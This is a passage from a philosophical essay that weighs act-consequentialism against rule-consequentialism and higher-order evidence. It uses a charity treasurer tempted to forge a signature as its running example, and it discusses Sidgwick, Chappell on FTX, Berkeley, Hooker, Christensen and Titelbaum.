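But some causes of error are weaker when she chooses a rule. She can choose it when she has nothing to gain from any particular answer. She can discuss a rule about signatures with her colleagues, though she could hardly discuss a planned forgery. She can also draw on many cases at once. If the error in her estimate for each forgery has a standard deviation of 20 lives, and the errors in 100 cases are independent, the error in the average estimate has a standard deviation of only 2. Averaging would not remove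 a bias that affects all 100 estimates, or the error from a consequence she overlooks every time. Wiland is right that choosing a rule doesn't cure bad judgement, but it doesn't follow that people judge rules as badly as they judge acts.

Global consequentialists can give a more general reply. They assess everything by its consequences, including acts, rules, motives and decision procedures. Greaves (2016), in *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*, adds that the assessment depends on the role a thing plays. The right act to perform is the one that would have the best consequences if performed. The right act to *try* to perform may be a different one, since trying can have effects of its own. Similarly, the best procedure for the treasurer to have may differ from the best one for her to try to adopt. If searching for a better rule would only do harm, she should stop searching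 and keep the one she learned as a child.

This reply shows that a consequentialist can assess procedures by their outcomes without telling people to choose them by calculating. But it doesn't explain how the treasurer can find a good one. At some point she has to rely on a way of thinking she hasn't tested, such as the habits she grew up with or the advice of people she trusts. That is true of anyone with any moral theory, but it means consequentialism helps her less than it seemed it would.

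Greaves also points out that the right act may not be the one that the right procedure selects or the right laws require, so someone in this position may reasonably ask which of the three to follow. Greaves leaves the question open in this paper, but *Global consequentialism* (Greaves 2020) defends the theory against the charge of inconsistency. The answer may depend partly on wording. Ord observes that Philip Pettit and Michael Smith apply the word "right" to acts, motives and rules, while Parfit uses "ought" only for acts and calls other things "best". In Parfit's terms, the treasurer ought to forge in a true exception, and her rule is merely the best one to have. These two claims are consistent, but they leave her without an "ought" that supports her refusal.

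### Keeping the theory secret

Act-consequentialism also has an implication about secrecy that has embarrassed many of its supporters. Sidgwick noticed that some exceptions are harmless only because few people make them, just as one traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. Universal celibacy would be disastrous, but people may choose celibacy freely because most others want to marry and would still want to if everyone agreed that celibacy is permissible. But people's aversion to lying depends on their belief that lying is wrong, and it would fade if they all came to think that a useful lie was permissible.

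Someone who tells a useful lie may therefore be relying on other people to reject his reasons for it. Sidgwick concludes that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend to others. He adds that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too. It may even be best for one person to do an act and everybody else to condemn it. Sidgwick thinks such cases are very rare and would disappear in a society of enlightened utilitarians, where nobody could count on others to follow different principles.

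The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors. In his picture, a small elite knows the real standard and governs everyone else by rules it doesn't fully believe in. de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and they think this helps explain how people can have good reason to accept consequentialism and still disapprove of some of its implications.

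A theory can be true even if it would be better for people not to believe it. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to reason as Kant recommended. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory, but this wouldn't show that consequentialism was false. In a remark on *esoteric morality*, Jonathan Glover similarly denies that a morality is incoherent merely because it would be better not to spread it. These replies answer the charge of inconsistency, but they do less to answer Williams's complaint about a society in which some people manage the beliefs of others.

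The treasurer's planned forgery is the sort of act that Sidgwick had in mind, because it would do good only if nobody heard of it. But secrecy also makes it more likely that she is mistaken, since nobody can check her figures. If she refuses, she can openly tell donors that she never forges signatures because she doesn't trust her own calculations in such cases, and they will probably trust her more for it. They may be less happy to learn that she thinks forgery would be right in a true exception, although this matters less if they also know that she doesn't trust herself to recognise one.

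Williams's governors can hide the standard from the people they govern, but a person who wanted to hide it from herself would have to be both the one hiding it and the one it was hidden from. The treasurer might think she would keep her rule more firmly if she believed forgery was wrong in itself. But she can't adopt this belief just because it would be useful, at least not while she remembers why she adopted it. She could spend her time with strict people, avoid thinking about exceptions, and perhaps believe it in ten years. By then she would no longer notice if the rule had stopped doing good.

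Railton thinks none of this is necessary. His sophisticated consequentialist knows why he has his dispositions but doesn't think about the reason all the time, just as a tennis player doesn't think about winning during every stroke. If Juan came to believe that his way of life was morally indefensible, he would try to change it. Williams doubted that one person could hold both outlooks, and he raised the same doubt against Hare. Someone who regards her honesty as a useful device may not be honest in quite the same way as someone who doesn't.

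This worry is serious for love, because Linda might be hurt to learn that Juan's devotion depended on its good effects. It is less serious for a rule based on self-distrust. When the treasurer thinks about why she keeps the rule, she only becomes less inclined to trust her figures, so she has no need to hide the standard from herself.

### Naive and prudent utilitarians

In his 2022 essay, Richard Yetter Chappell contrasts the naive utilitarian, who acts on a crude count of the obvious consequences, with the prudent utilitarian, who has the same goal but knows that such counts are usually mistaken when they favour violating someone's rights. He compares the prudent utilitarian to an archer on a windy day, who has to aim to one side of the target to hit it. A master archer makes this adjustment without thinking, and similarly a prudent utilitarian will hardly ever consider violating people's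 rights.

Chappell distinguishes this view from Railton's. Railton's consequentialist may have any motives that lead to good results, and like Juan he will sometimes knowingly do what is worse. The prudent utilitarian always aims at the best outcome. She refuses to violate rights because she thinks refusing has the higher expected value, given her own unreliability. If she is correct, her refusal is right by the expected-value standard, and she doesn't need Clare's excuse. But it is then less clear that she is keeping a firm rule, since she may only be calculating more carefully.

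Chappell published the essay in November 2022, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was collapsing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and he had promised to give away most of his fortune. Billions of dollars of customers' deposits had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research, and FTX couldn't pay the customers back. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

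Bankman-Fried's motives are still in dispute. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think utilitarians could justify rules against lying and stealing. He denied that he had meant to defraud anyone, and soon after the collapse he told a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. If he was only greedy or careless, we can learn little from the case about people who sincerely calculate for the general good. Some critics nevertheless complained that philosophers were blaming one man's character and refusing to ask whether the theory makes its followers more dangerous. Chappell's distinction answers part of this complaint, because prudent utilitarians wouldn't have gambled with the deposits, but people who misuse the theory may also think of themselves as prudent.

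Chappell has also suggested that a belief in absolute duties may merely compensate for naive calculation. Suppose someone thinks that lying and stealing are effective ways of doing good, but also believes that they are forbidden whatever they achieve. On Chappell's view both beliefs are mistaken, yet this person will behave quite well, because the second belief prevents the harm that the first would cause. Someone who corrects only the second mistake may behave worse than before, like a student who gives up absolute duties after a philosophy course but still thinks that cheating works. Chappell recommends correcting both mistakes together, and thinks that people who can't do this may do best to keep both.

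This resembles Sidgwick's worry about teaching utilitarianism to people who would apply it badly, but Chappell discusses it openly and says he won't lie about it. The danger may also be smaller than he suggests. Most people are surer that they shouldn't lie or steal than of any moral theory. Someone who became a consequentialist would therefore be more likely to conclude that cheating doesn't work than to start cheating.

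Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, returns to people who follow abstract arguments to extreme conclusions. He recalls a bet that Bankman-Fried said he would accept, with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and everything of value in it and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. The expected result is 1.02 times the world's present value. Ten such bets would raise the expected value by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything survived would be about 1 in 840. The gain also depends on a very precise estimate, because if the chance of success were really 49 per cent, each bet would have an expected loss of 2 per cent.

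Chappell thinks people should still follow some unusual arguments, because conventional opinion has accepted slavery and other great wrongs. He would let people act on such arguments to help neglected groups, but not to steal or kill. He also recommends dividing one's resources among several moral outlooks, so that no single argument determines how all of them are used.

Chappell argues that rejecting consequentialism, which many people see as the way to prevent violence for good causes, doesn't help when the stakes are highest. Moderate deontologists hold that some acts are usually wrong even if they have the best outcome, but they also allow exceptions when enough is at stake. He thinks people instead need a sincere belief that bad means will defeat good ends. This is a little unfair to moderate deontologists, who require a much larger apparent gain than consequentialists do before they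 break a rule. That requirement prevents many ordinary mistakes, though not the very large ones that worry Chappell.

He also says that people should test a possible exception by asking whether it is legitimate by common-sense standards, like lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Those standards may reflect information that is hard to include in a calculation, and people can also use them to predict how others will react. The treasurer can apply this test without estimating the chance of discovery. Many people would probably forgive a forged signature if everyone else had refused to help and patients were dying, but far fewer would accept it before Thursday, while the bank was still considering the loan.

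## Putting the rules into the standard of right and wrong

An act-consequentialist treasurer has to admit that forging the signature would be right in a true exception. A rule-consequentialist treasurer can hold that it would be wrong even if it saved forty lives, because the best rules for everyone forbid it, at least while the bank and the trustees might still find the money. But she then has to explain why a rule justified by the good it usually does should settle what is right in a case where following it does harm.

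### Berkeley on obedience

The idea is at least three centuries old. Berkeley, best known today for denying that matter exists, argued in *Passive Obedience* (1712) that subjects must never take up arms against their rulers, even when the public good plainly seems to require it. The book grew out of three sermons he gave to students at Trinity College, Dublin, where he was a young fellow.

Berkeley starts from the claim that God wants the well-being of all people, in every nation and age. People could serve this end by doing whatever seems best for the public on each occasion, or by keeping fixed rules that would promote general well-being if everyone kept them. Berkeley rejects deciding case by case, partly because good people often lack the judgement for it, and even the wisest don't know all the hidden circumstances and consequences of an act. It is far easier to tell whether an act breaks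 a rule than whether it will do more good than harm.

He also worries about how we could judge one another. If the only rule is to do what one honestly thinks best, nobody can tell whether a particular act of perjury was a crime, since the perjurer may have thought that lying was best. Similarly, an auditor who found the treasurer's forgery couldn't say whether she had done wrong until he knew what she had believed about the epidemic, the bank and the donors.

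Berkeley warns that tenderness and benevolence are passions, which people must restrain like any others. He thinks they are more dangerous than the rest because they look like goodness. This warning closely fits the treasurer, who would have a more obvious reason to suspect her own reasoning if she wanted the money for herself.

Berkeley concludes that moral prohibitions are absolute. Commands to act can't be, because a person often can't carry out two of them at once, but anyone can keep every prohibition, if necessary by doing nothing. This shows only that people could keep absolute prohibitions. His main reason for having them is that if people may break a rule whenever the public good seems to require it, they are again relying on their own judgement. He adds that God doesn't suspend the law of gravity when a prince on whom a kingdom depends falls off a cliff.

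The main reason is a good argument against exceptions that each person applies by estimating the public good, but a much weaker one against exceptions that other people can check. Berkeley allows killing in war and in self-defence, and explains that the real rule forbids murder, not killing. But if we can narrow a rule by describing the act more exactly, we need a way to choose between descriptions, and it is hard to see how we could do this without comparing the consequences of each version.

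Someone might also object that people have to use their own judgement to discover the rules. Berkeley replies that they will agree much more about general rules than about what to do on particular occasions, when their views are usually narrow and self-interested.

Berkeley says that the good of mankind guides us in framing the rules, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls him arguably the first rule-consequentialist. That label needs some care, because he thinks the rules bind us by God's will. *Passive Obedience and Berkeley's Moral Philosophy* (Häyry 2012) explains that, for Berkeley, the tendency of the rules to promote well-being is how we can recognise them. He also thinks that God will reward good people in another life for what they suffer by keeping the rules. Berkeley can therefore explain why a rule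 still binds someone when it does harm. A consequentialist who leaves God out needs a different explanation, and cannot promise that the cholera patients will be compensated.

### How Hooker chooses the rules

In Hooker's version of the theory, the best-known modern one, the best code of rules is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. Hooker uses "internalise" to mean believing a rule and being disposed to follow it.

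Earlier versions of rule-consequentialism compared codes by what would happen if people obeyed them. Hooker's wording also counts the effects that rules have on people besides changing how they act. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker gives the example of a rule that tells everyone always to do what is impartially best. Getting people to obey it every time might require weakening their love for their families until they cared no more about family than about strangers. They would then obey the rule but care rather little about anything.

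Teaching a code also takes effort, which can change which code is best. Suppose a simple code would have a value of *n* once people had accepted it, and a more complicated and demanding one would have a value of *n* + 5. If the effort of teaching reduces the value by 1 for the simple code and by 7 for the other, the totals are *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code is better. Hooker counts only the effort of teaching people who haven't yet learned any morality. Otherwise a sexist code could come out best just because it would be hard to talk people out of it.

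The theory assumes that some people will never accept the code. If everyone had fully internalised a rule against forgery, nobody would forge anything, and teaching people to check signatures or punish forgers would be a waste of effort. Hooker suggests assuming that about 90 per cent of people accept the code, and admits that the exact figure is arbitrary. Holly Smith points out that which code is best also depends on what the other 10 per cent believe. Some later rule-consequentialists avoid choosing a figure by comparing the expected value of *teaching* each code to everyone, however many people end up accepting it.

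Hooker uses expected value because he wants to keep wrongness closely tied to blame, and people can't know which code would actually turn out best. If two codes have the same expected value, he prefers the one closer to conventional morality, since social changes tend to have unexpected effects, most of which seem bad. This is a kind of distrust of our own judgement about whole codes, not about single acts.

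The winning code includes the familiar prohibitions and the rule about preventing disasters. It also requires people to look after their families and friends and to help others up to a point, and it would presumably forbid forging signatures.

### Whether the exceptions would swallow the rule

Suppose the code forbids forging signatures, but in one case forging would do more good. A code that allowed forgery in cases exactly like that one would seem to be better. The same reasoning applies to every other case in which keeping the rule does less good, so the code should gain exceptions until it requires exactly what act-consequentialism requires. David Lyons pressed this objection in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). If it succeeds, rule-consequentialism is only a more complicated way of stating act-consequentialism, and the treasurer should forge whenever forging really would do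 more good.

The argument works if we compare codes by what would happen if everyone followed them perfectly, but it fails if we compare them by what would happen if real people learned them. If the treasurer perfectly followed a rule that allowed forgery whenever it would do more good, she would gain 10*g* over her thousand decisions compared with never forging. But she mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary cases for exceptions, so she loses 486*g* when she *tries* to follow this rule.

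An exception for "whenever it would do more good" is very easy to teach, but people will misuse it and stop trusting one another's signatures. Nobody could learn a long list of specific exceptions, and such a list would also give people more chances to persuade themselves that some exception covered what they already wanted to do.

The best code could still include a few exceptions. Suppose treasurers would use an exception for epidemics correctly four times, gaining *g* each time, and misuse it once, losing 10*g*. The code is better without that exception. But if two trustees had to confirm in writing that nothing else would work, and this reduced misuse by 90%, the exception would gain 4*g* and lose *g*. It would then be worth including if the burden of teaching it were less than 3*g*.

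So Hooker's version of the theory doesn't collapse into act-consequentialism, but how much the two differ depends on how badly people judge and how slowly they learn. In a society of Hare's archangels, who know everything and have no bias, most of the case for simple rules would disappear. Some critics object to this dependence itself, because they think certain moral rules hold necessarily, whatever human nature happens to be like.

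### Rule worship

If the theory doesn't collapse, it condemns some acts that would have the best outcome, which Smart called rule worship. Rajczi's *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* collects several of Smart's statements of the objection. In one of them, Smart asks why a rule-utilitarian who recommends a rule because he cares about human happiness should tell anyone to keep it when he *knows* that keeping it will not be most beneficial in the present case. In one of Smart's examples, a man on a desert island promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he decides that a hospital could do more good with the money.

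Smart can understand why someone would do an act because it has the best outcome, but not why anyone would do it because it belongs to a class of acts that usually have the best outcome. He compares this to picking a man to play for Australia just because all his brothers have played.

The brothers' record would be useful to selectors who had never seen the man play, or who knew they were poor judges of players. The treasurer is in a similar position, because she doesn't know that forging would be best, and the usual results of forgery are evidence about this case. Smart's objection therefore counts against rule-consequentialism but not against her reason for refusing. Under rule-consequentialism, forging is wrong even for someone who knows that the case is a true exception. Following the rule then is like leaving out a player whom everyone has seen play brilliantly because his brothers played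 badly.

Many rule-consequentialists have replied that people would do more good if they accepted rule-consequentialism than if they accepted act-consequentialism. Law (1999) argues that this reply confuses a standard of rightness with a decision procedure. The reply supports deciding by rules, which act-consequentialists already recommend, but it doesn't show that an act is wrong because it breaks a rule. Hooker accepts much the same point in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, which distinguishes the question of which theory it would be best for people to accept from that of which theory is correct, and the answers may differ.

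Hooker argues for rule-consequentialism on the grounds that it best explains the moral convictions we still hold after careful thought and gives them an impartial justification. His argument doesn't start from the aim of doing as much good as possible. Most people are convinced that it is wrong to murder someone even if the murder would do slightly more good than any alternative. They also think that a mother may give something of her own to her child even if a stranger would gain slightly more from it. Rule-consequentialism supports both convictions, while act-consequentialism contradicts them. The philosopher W. D. Ross accepted similar rules without any deeper principle behind them. Hooker thinks rule-consequentialism has the advantage of explaining them all with a single impartial principle.

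On this approach, the charge of incoherence seems to fail. The theory consists of a claim about how to select rules and a claim that the selected rules determine which acts are wrong, and neither is a commitment to maximise the good. A person who accepts the theory needn't have that commitment either. Hooker imagines Sue, whose deepest moral aim is to do what she can defend impartially. She thinks she can defend acting on impartially justified rules, and that rule-consequentialism gives the best account of what those rules are. She isn't acting against her aims when she keeps a rule even though breaking it would do more good.

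Law accepts that this avoids the original dilemma, in which the theory either collapses or is incoherent, but argues that the theory is hard to motivate without a concern to maximise the good, and that Hooker's appeal to our convictions doesn't justify it. The appeal won't persuade someone who thinks many of those convictions are prejudices. It may be more persuasive to someone who distrusts her own calculations, since many people with no stake in this outbreak share her conviction that forgery is wrong.

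Even so, the treasurer can't simply borrow Sue's defence. She began by agreeing that only the outcome matters in the end, and she turned to rules because she thought they would help her do more good. If she keeps that starting point, Smart's question still applies to her. If she gives it up, she can be a coherent rule-consequentialist, but she has changed her reason for refusing.

### What reason there is to keep the rule

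Rajczi thinks that Hooker defeats the usual form of the incoherence objection but not a version about moral reasons. Suppose one act would do the most good but the best code requires a different one. Rule-consequentialists rank codes by how much good they would do, which suggests that more of this good is better. Plausibly, we have moral reason to bring about good, and stronger reason to bring about more of it. We would then have most moral reason to break the code. But a moral theory should be able to explain why we have decisive moral reason to do what it requires.

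Rajczi limits the objection to moral reasons because a wider version would apply to too many theories. Some act-consequentialists admit that a person may lack sufficient reason, all things considered, to make the sacrifices morality demands, and nobody calls their theory incoherent for that.

None of this follows strictly from rule-consequentialism, so its defenders can look elsewhere for a reason to follow the code. They might say that the value of persons matters fundamentally, but it is hard to see why the patients' value should lead the treasurer to follow the rules that would do most good if people generally accepted them, instead of simply helping the patients. Parfit argued that the best rules are also the only ones that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. That would explain why we should follow them, but Rajczi objects that the theory would then have a Kantian foundation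 instead of a consequentialist one.

The remaining option is to say that when the best code forbids an act, that is in itself a decisive moral reason against it. Rajczi finds this consistent but unsatisfying, because it leaves people puzzled about why they should keep a rule whose benefits depend on general acceptance when others don't accept it, or why the code should maximise well-being rather than, say, equality. He considers this a weakness that we should weigh against those of rival theories, rather than a refutation.

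This drawback is serious for the treasurer. She wants to know why she should refuse if her figures are right and forty people will die. The answer "Because the best code forbids it" only repeats the claim she wants explained.

She wouldn't necessarily escape the problem by giving up consequentialism. Wiland (2010), in *The Incoherence Objection in Moral Theory*, argues that Smart's complaint is an instance of a more general objection that also applies to some nonconsequentialist theories. His example is contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose the point of these principles is to let us justify our conduct to one another. The treasurer might be able to justify this one forgery to everybody it affects, including the donor, even though it breaks one of these principles. A contractualist who still calls the forgery wrong seems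 to care more about the principle than about its point. Wiland doesn't claim that every theory with rules has this problem, and he describes a way for nonconsequentialists to avoid it. He also sets aside versions of rule-utilitarianism like Hooker's, in which the value of the rules doesn't come only from the results of general compliance.

### Rules for a better world than this one

Critics also object that the code that would work best if most people accepted it may be a bad guide to the actual world. Berkeley's rule of obedience has this weakness. It might work well if rulers kept the moral law too, but when a tyrant makes it work badly, Berkeley blames the tyrant and keeps the rule. In the treasurer's case, the best code might require every charity to keep an emergency fund. If they all did, no treasurer would need to consider forgery, but her charity's fund is empty.

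A rule to prevent disasters handles the worst cases. It doesn't help when the code requires a large sacrifice that does no good because nobody else is making it, such as giving something up for the environment. Douglas Portmore has argued that a person in this situation lacks sufficient reason to comply. According to Hooker, Parfit replied that the rules should be the best ones across different levels of acceptance, and that one of them would tell people not to make sacrifices that do no good.

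Jussi Suikkanen has proposed a hybrid of act- and rule-consequentialism to deal with both this objection and Smart's. In his view, the best code helps determine how good an outcome is from the agent's point of view, rather than directly settling which acts are right. Lives saved and well-being count for every agent, as act-consequentialists say, but it is also good, relative to an agent, that she acts from a virtue such as honesty. The best code gives the virtues their content. A virtue here is a settled disposition that would do good if people generally had it and that is also desirable in the world as it is.

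The hybrid view seems to give sensible answers in many cases. Suppose a father has promised to take his two children to the park, but would do slightly more good by taking his neighbours' three instead. The value of keeping his promise can outweigh the difference. Or suppose ten people have fallen off a ship, and ten passengers on deck could each throw one lifejacket, but only one of them helps. The best code might require only one lifejacket from each passenger, since that would be enough if everyone helped. On the hybrid view, the passenger who is helping should clearly throw more.

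In the treasurer's case, the value of acting honestly would count against forging, and the forty lives would count in favour. This gives her a reason to refuse that isn't just devotion to a rule. But she has to weigh it against her own estimate of the lives she would save, and if she overestimates by enough, that estimate will outweigh the value of honesty. The hybrid gives her only a presumption against forging, when she was looking for a rule that her figures couldn't override.

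### One code for good and bad judges

On Hooker's theory, people's errors help determine which code is best, because they make it dangerous to let everyone forge signatures when it seems useful. But once the code forbids forgery, the treasurer's own reliability doesn't affect whether forging is wrong. Even if she could foresee every consequence and forged a signature in a true exception that the code didn't allow for, she would act just as wrongly as a careless colleague who did the same.

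The evidence about error also can't show by itself that breaking the rule is wrong. An act-consequentialist can accept all the findings about hiring managers and bail judges and conclude only that people should decide by rules. To conclude that forging is *wrong*, the treasurer also needs the premise that the best code determines which acts are wrong. No statistics about bad judgement support that premise, and Hooker instead defends it by arguing that it fits our moral convictions.

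Act-consequentialists ask which decision procedure would be best for each person to have, so their answer can vary with the person's abilities, whereas Hooker asks which single code would be best for everyone to have. Suppose 98 out of 100 treasurers have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the other two have a rate of 0.05 per cent. Over a thousand decisions, each of the two careful treasurers would gain 4.05*g* by using her own judgement. The code could include an exemption for unusually reliable people, but others would claim it too. If just one of the 98 wrongly thought she qualified, she would lose 486*g*, sixty times what the two careful treasurers would gain together.

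This is a good reason not to put the exemption in a public code. It is less clear that it makes the careful treasurers' forgeries wrong, if the treasurers really are as reliable as they think and nobody else would follow their example. Some rule-consequentialists allow the rules to differ between groups or even individuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This lets the rules take a person's own record into account, but it gives up some of what attracts Hooker to a shared code, such as the idea that morality is a collective enterprise with public rules.

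A treasurer with unusually bad judgement has the opposite problem. If she knows that she panics in epidemics and sees disasters that aren't there, she might do best never to use the exception for disasters. But the code requires people to prevent disasters, with no separate rule for those who panic. If forgery was the only way to save the patients and she refused, she would be acting wrongly on Hooker's theory, even though never forging was the safest policy for her.

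## Weighing one's calculation against one's record of error

When a treasurer learns that she panics in epidemics, she learns about herself but nothing new about cholera, banks or auditors. It isn't obvious how this should affect her estimate that forging the signature would save 23 lives on balance. If she should lower the estimate until refusing looks better, then refusing doesn't go against her own judgement.

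She now has higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether her reasoning is sound rather than about the question she is reasoning about. The standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is of a pilot named Aisha who is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the gauges, does the calculation and concludes, correctly, that she has. Then she notices her altitude. At this height a shortage of oxygen can impair people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed, and pilots who do this sort of calculation get the right answer only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it would be reckless of her to head out over the Pacific.

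Christensen (2010) points out in *Higher-Order Evidence* that evidence of this kind matters to one person and not to another. Someone on the ground with the same gauge readings could ignore Aisha's altitude. Similarly, the treasurer's log of past mistakes is a reason for her to doubt her figure of +23, but not for a colleague who reached the same figure separately. The fact that most forgeries do harm, however, is ordinary evidence about forgery, so the colleague should take it into account too.

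### Letting the record lower the estimate

David Christensen, Adam Elga and Sophie Horowitz all hold that higher-order evidence can make it no longer rational to hold a conclusion, even if the reasoning behind it was correct. In one of Christensen's examples, a hospital doctor prescribes a treatment and then hears from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He should be less confident in the prescription until he has rechecked it.

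In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen suggests how far evidence of unreliability should lower a person's confidence. Alicia solves a logic puzzle about birthdays and is 99 per cent sure of her answer. She then learns that someone slipped her a drug beforehand, and that people who feel this sure after taking it are wrong 30 per cent of the time. Christensen thinks her confidence should fall to about 70 per cent, even if her reasoning was flawless. In his view, she should treat herself as a measuring device and ask how often a device with her record is right when it gives this reading.

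The treasurer can do the same. Her log lists 13 times when she judged that she should break a rule, and she was right four times. If the forgery is like those cases, the chance that forging is better is 4 in 13, or about 31 per cent. If a right breach does an amount of good *g* and a wrong one does ten times as much harm, the expected result of forging is 0.31*g* − 0.69 × 10*g*, or about −6.6*g*. Refusing is then the better act by her own best estimate. She may still need a rule to make her stick to that estimate under pressure, but she isn't acting against her judgement when she follows the rule.

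This method can also raise an estimate. Christensen imagines a hiker who puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent and then learns that she tends to be too hopeful about the weather. She should then put the chance above 50 per cent. Similarly, if a treasurer found from her log that she had nearly always exaggerated the harm from breaking rules, she should judge forging more favourably than she first calculated.

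### Independence

The treasurer might reply that her record doesn't matter, because this time she is right. She would argue as follows.

1. Patients will die without the medicine and discovery is unlikely, so forging would do more good than harm.
2. I concluded that forging would do more good than harm.
3. So my judgement was correct this time, and my record is no reason to doubt it.

But step 1 is the calculation that the treasurer's record gives her reason to doubt. People who had miscalculated could use the same argument with equal confidence. Christensen imagines watching videos of people on a drug that impairs reasoning, who insist that they must be immune because they can just see that their absurd answers are correct. The treasurer's argument isn't circular in the most familiar way, since none of its premises assumes that she is reliable. But if she were wrong, it would seem to give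 her the same evidence of her reliability.

Christensen rules out such arguments with a principle called Independence. When someone gets evidence about how reliable her reasoning is, she should assess its reliability without relying on that reasoning or on the support that her original evidence directly gives to the conclusion. Redoing the sum therefore doesn't help the treasurer, because even if she gets +23 again, she has used the same doubtful ability.

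The treasurer may still use facts about her reasoning. Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. They are usually equally accurate, but one of them is bad at sums with sevens in them, and today's bill has three sevens. The other may take this into account, but he may not assume that his own answer is right and conclude that his friend is wrong. Similarly, the treasurer may note that she counted the patients instead of guessing, if estimates based on counts have usually been better.

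Horowitz also argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone who could dismiss one warning by appealing to her own conclusion could do so every time, and so credit herself with an excellent record. The treasurer could mark all 13 judgements in her log correct on the grounds that her calculations had favoured each of them. To avoid this, she needs a colleague to judge the outcomes.

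If a treasurer reasoned perfectly and her case is a true exception, Independence still requires her to set aside good evidence, which leaves her with a less accurate belief than if she had ignored her record. Christensen accepts this. He thinks people with strong reasons for self-doubt cannot give all their evidence its due, so their beliefs fall short of an ideal even when they respond as well as they can.

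Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) raises a more general objection in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*. If evidence of error can defeat any rule for forming beliefs, it can also defeat the rule about when to give way to such evidence. Any further rule added to deal with that case could be defeated in the same way. The regress stops if some rule is immune to defeat, but then it is unclear why the ordinary rules of evidence couldn't be immune too. In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee defends defeat and argues that one of Lasonen-Aarnio's supporting arguments relies on an unjustifiable assumption.

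Elga faced a version of this problem. He had argued that people should move towards the opinions of equally competent people who disagree with them, but many equally competent philosophers disagreed with this principle. He replied that the principle doesn't apply to itself. Christensen answers that people should follow the principle even when they have good reason to doubt it, so they will sometimes hold beliefs they doubt are rational.

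### Trusting correct reasoning

Aisha's calculation was correct, and some philosophers think she should stand by it. Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". A pilot with a broken gauge can rationally be wrong about how much fuel she has, but on Titelbaum's view she can't rationally be wrong about which conclusions her evidence supports if she could work that out by reasoning alone.

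Titelbaum starts from the premise that it is irrational to believe something while also believing that one's situation forbids that belief. Suppose a rule required us to believe whatever reliable people tell us, and a reliable person told us that it is irrational to believe what people tell us. If we followed the rule, we would believe this statement and also believe that we shouldn't. The rule therefore needs an exception for false statements about what rationality requires, and Titelbaum argues that other rules about evidence need the same exception. If he is right, no amount of evidence can make it rational to have false beliefs about what rationality requires.

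He applies this to Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic and work from the same figures. Greg gets the right answer and Ben makes a slip. When they discover that they disagree, Greg should keep his answer.

Someone could also defend this position with a dilemma. If the treasurer reasoned correctly, her record is misleading in this case. If she reasoned badly, her original evidence already required her to correct the mistake, so the record adds nothing. The obvious reply is that she doesn't know which is true, and her record is some of the best evidence she has for deciding.

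Titelbaum's view looks dogmatic when the evidence of error is overwhelming. It seems that Greg should give up his answer if a thousand people who are much better at arithmetic all disagree with him. Titelbaum calls this the best argument he knows against standing firm. He replies that if enough experts can make it rational for Greg to reject what his evidence entails, they could also make it rational for him to accept almost any false view about what rationality requires, which Titelbaum thinks he has shown is impossible. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) argues against the thesis itself. Like several other replies, it starts from the platitude that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken.

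Even if Titelbaum is right, his thesis is of little help to the treasurer, because it applies to people who have reasoned correctly and her 5 per cent is largely a guess. Her evidence about auditors and donors may support 12 per cent equally well, in which case correct reasoning would not have led her to +23.

### Believing something and doubting one's grounds for it

Lasonen-Aarnio defends a third position, that Aisha may be confident she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this. *Enkrasia or evidentialism?* argues that people can have misleading evidence about what their evidence supports, just as they can about any other fact. If beliefs should follow the evidence, someone's evidence can then support a conclusion and also support the belief that it doesn't. Philosophers call holding both beliefs epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting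 against one's better judgement.

Titelbaum discusses a moral example of this kind by Brian Weatherson. Frances correctly believes that people may lie to prevent a serious wrong. Brilliant professors then give her much stronger arguments that lying is wrong than any she can give for her own view. A man with an axe comes to the door looking for her flatmate. Weatherson says that Frances should lie and also believe she is doing wrong. Titelbaum replies that the professors' knowledge of ethics gives her the same reason to follow their advice as to believe it, so she can't have decisive reason to do only one.

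On the third position, the treasurer may believe that forging would save lives and also that she has no good grounds for believing it. Many people who keep a firm rule are in this state of mind, but it is uncomfortable. Forging would mean risking lives on a belief she thinks is unfounded, while refusing would leave her open to the original charge, because she still believes that forging would be better.

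Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that something is wrong with people in this state, and she thinks it is that they show bad dispositions, even when the belief is justified. Someone who keeps a belief despite a credible warning will usually keep other beliefs despite other warnings, and most of those warnings will be right. It would be better still to yield only to accurate warnings, but she thinks this is "not normally humanly feasible", because we would have to be sensitive to errors that we had failed to detect. This resembles the case for a firm rule. A treasurer who commits forgery in a case that really is an exception to the rule may have a justified belief, but she has it because she tends to ignore warnings, and that tendency does harm in most of the cases where it operates.

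### Telling good warnings from bad

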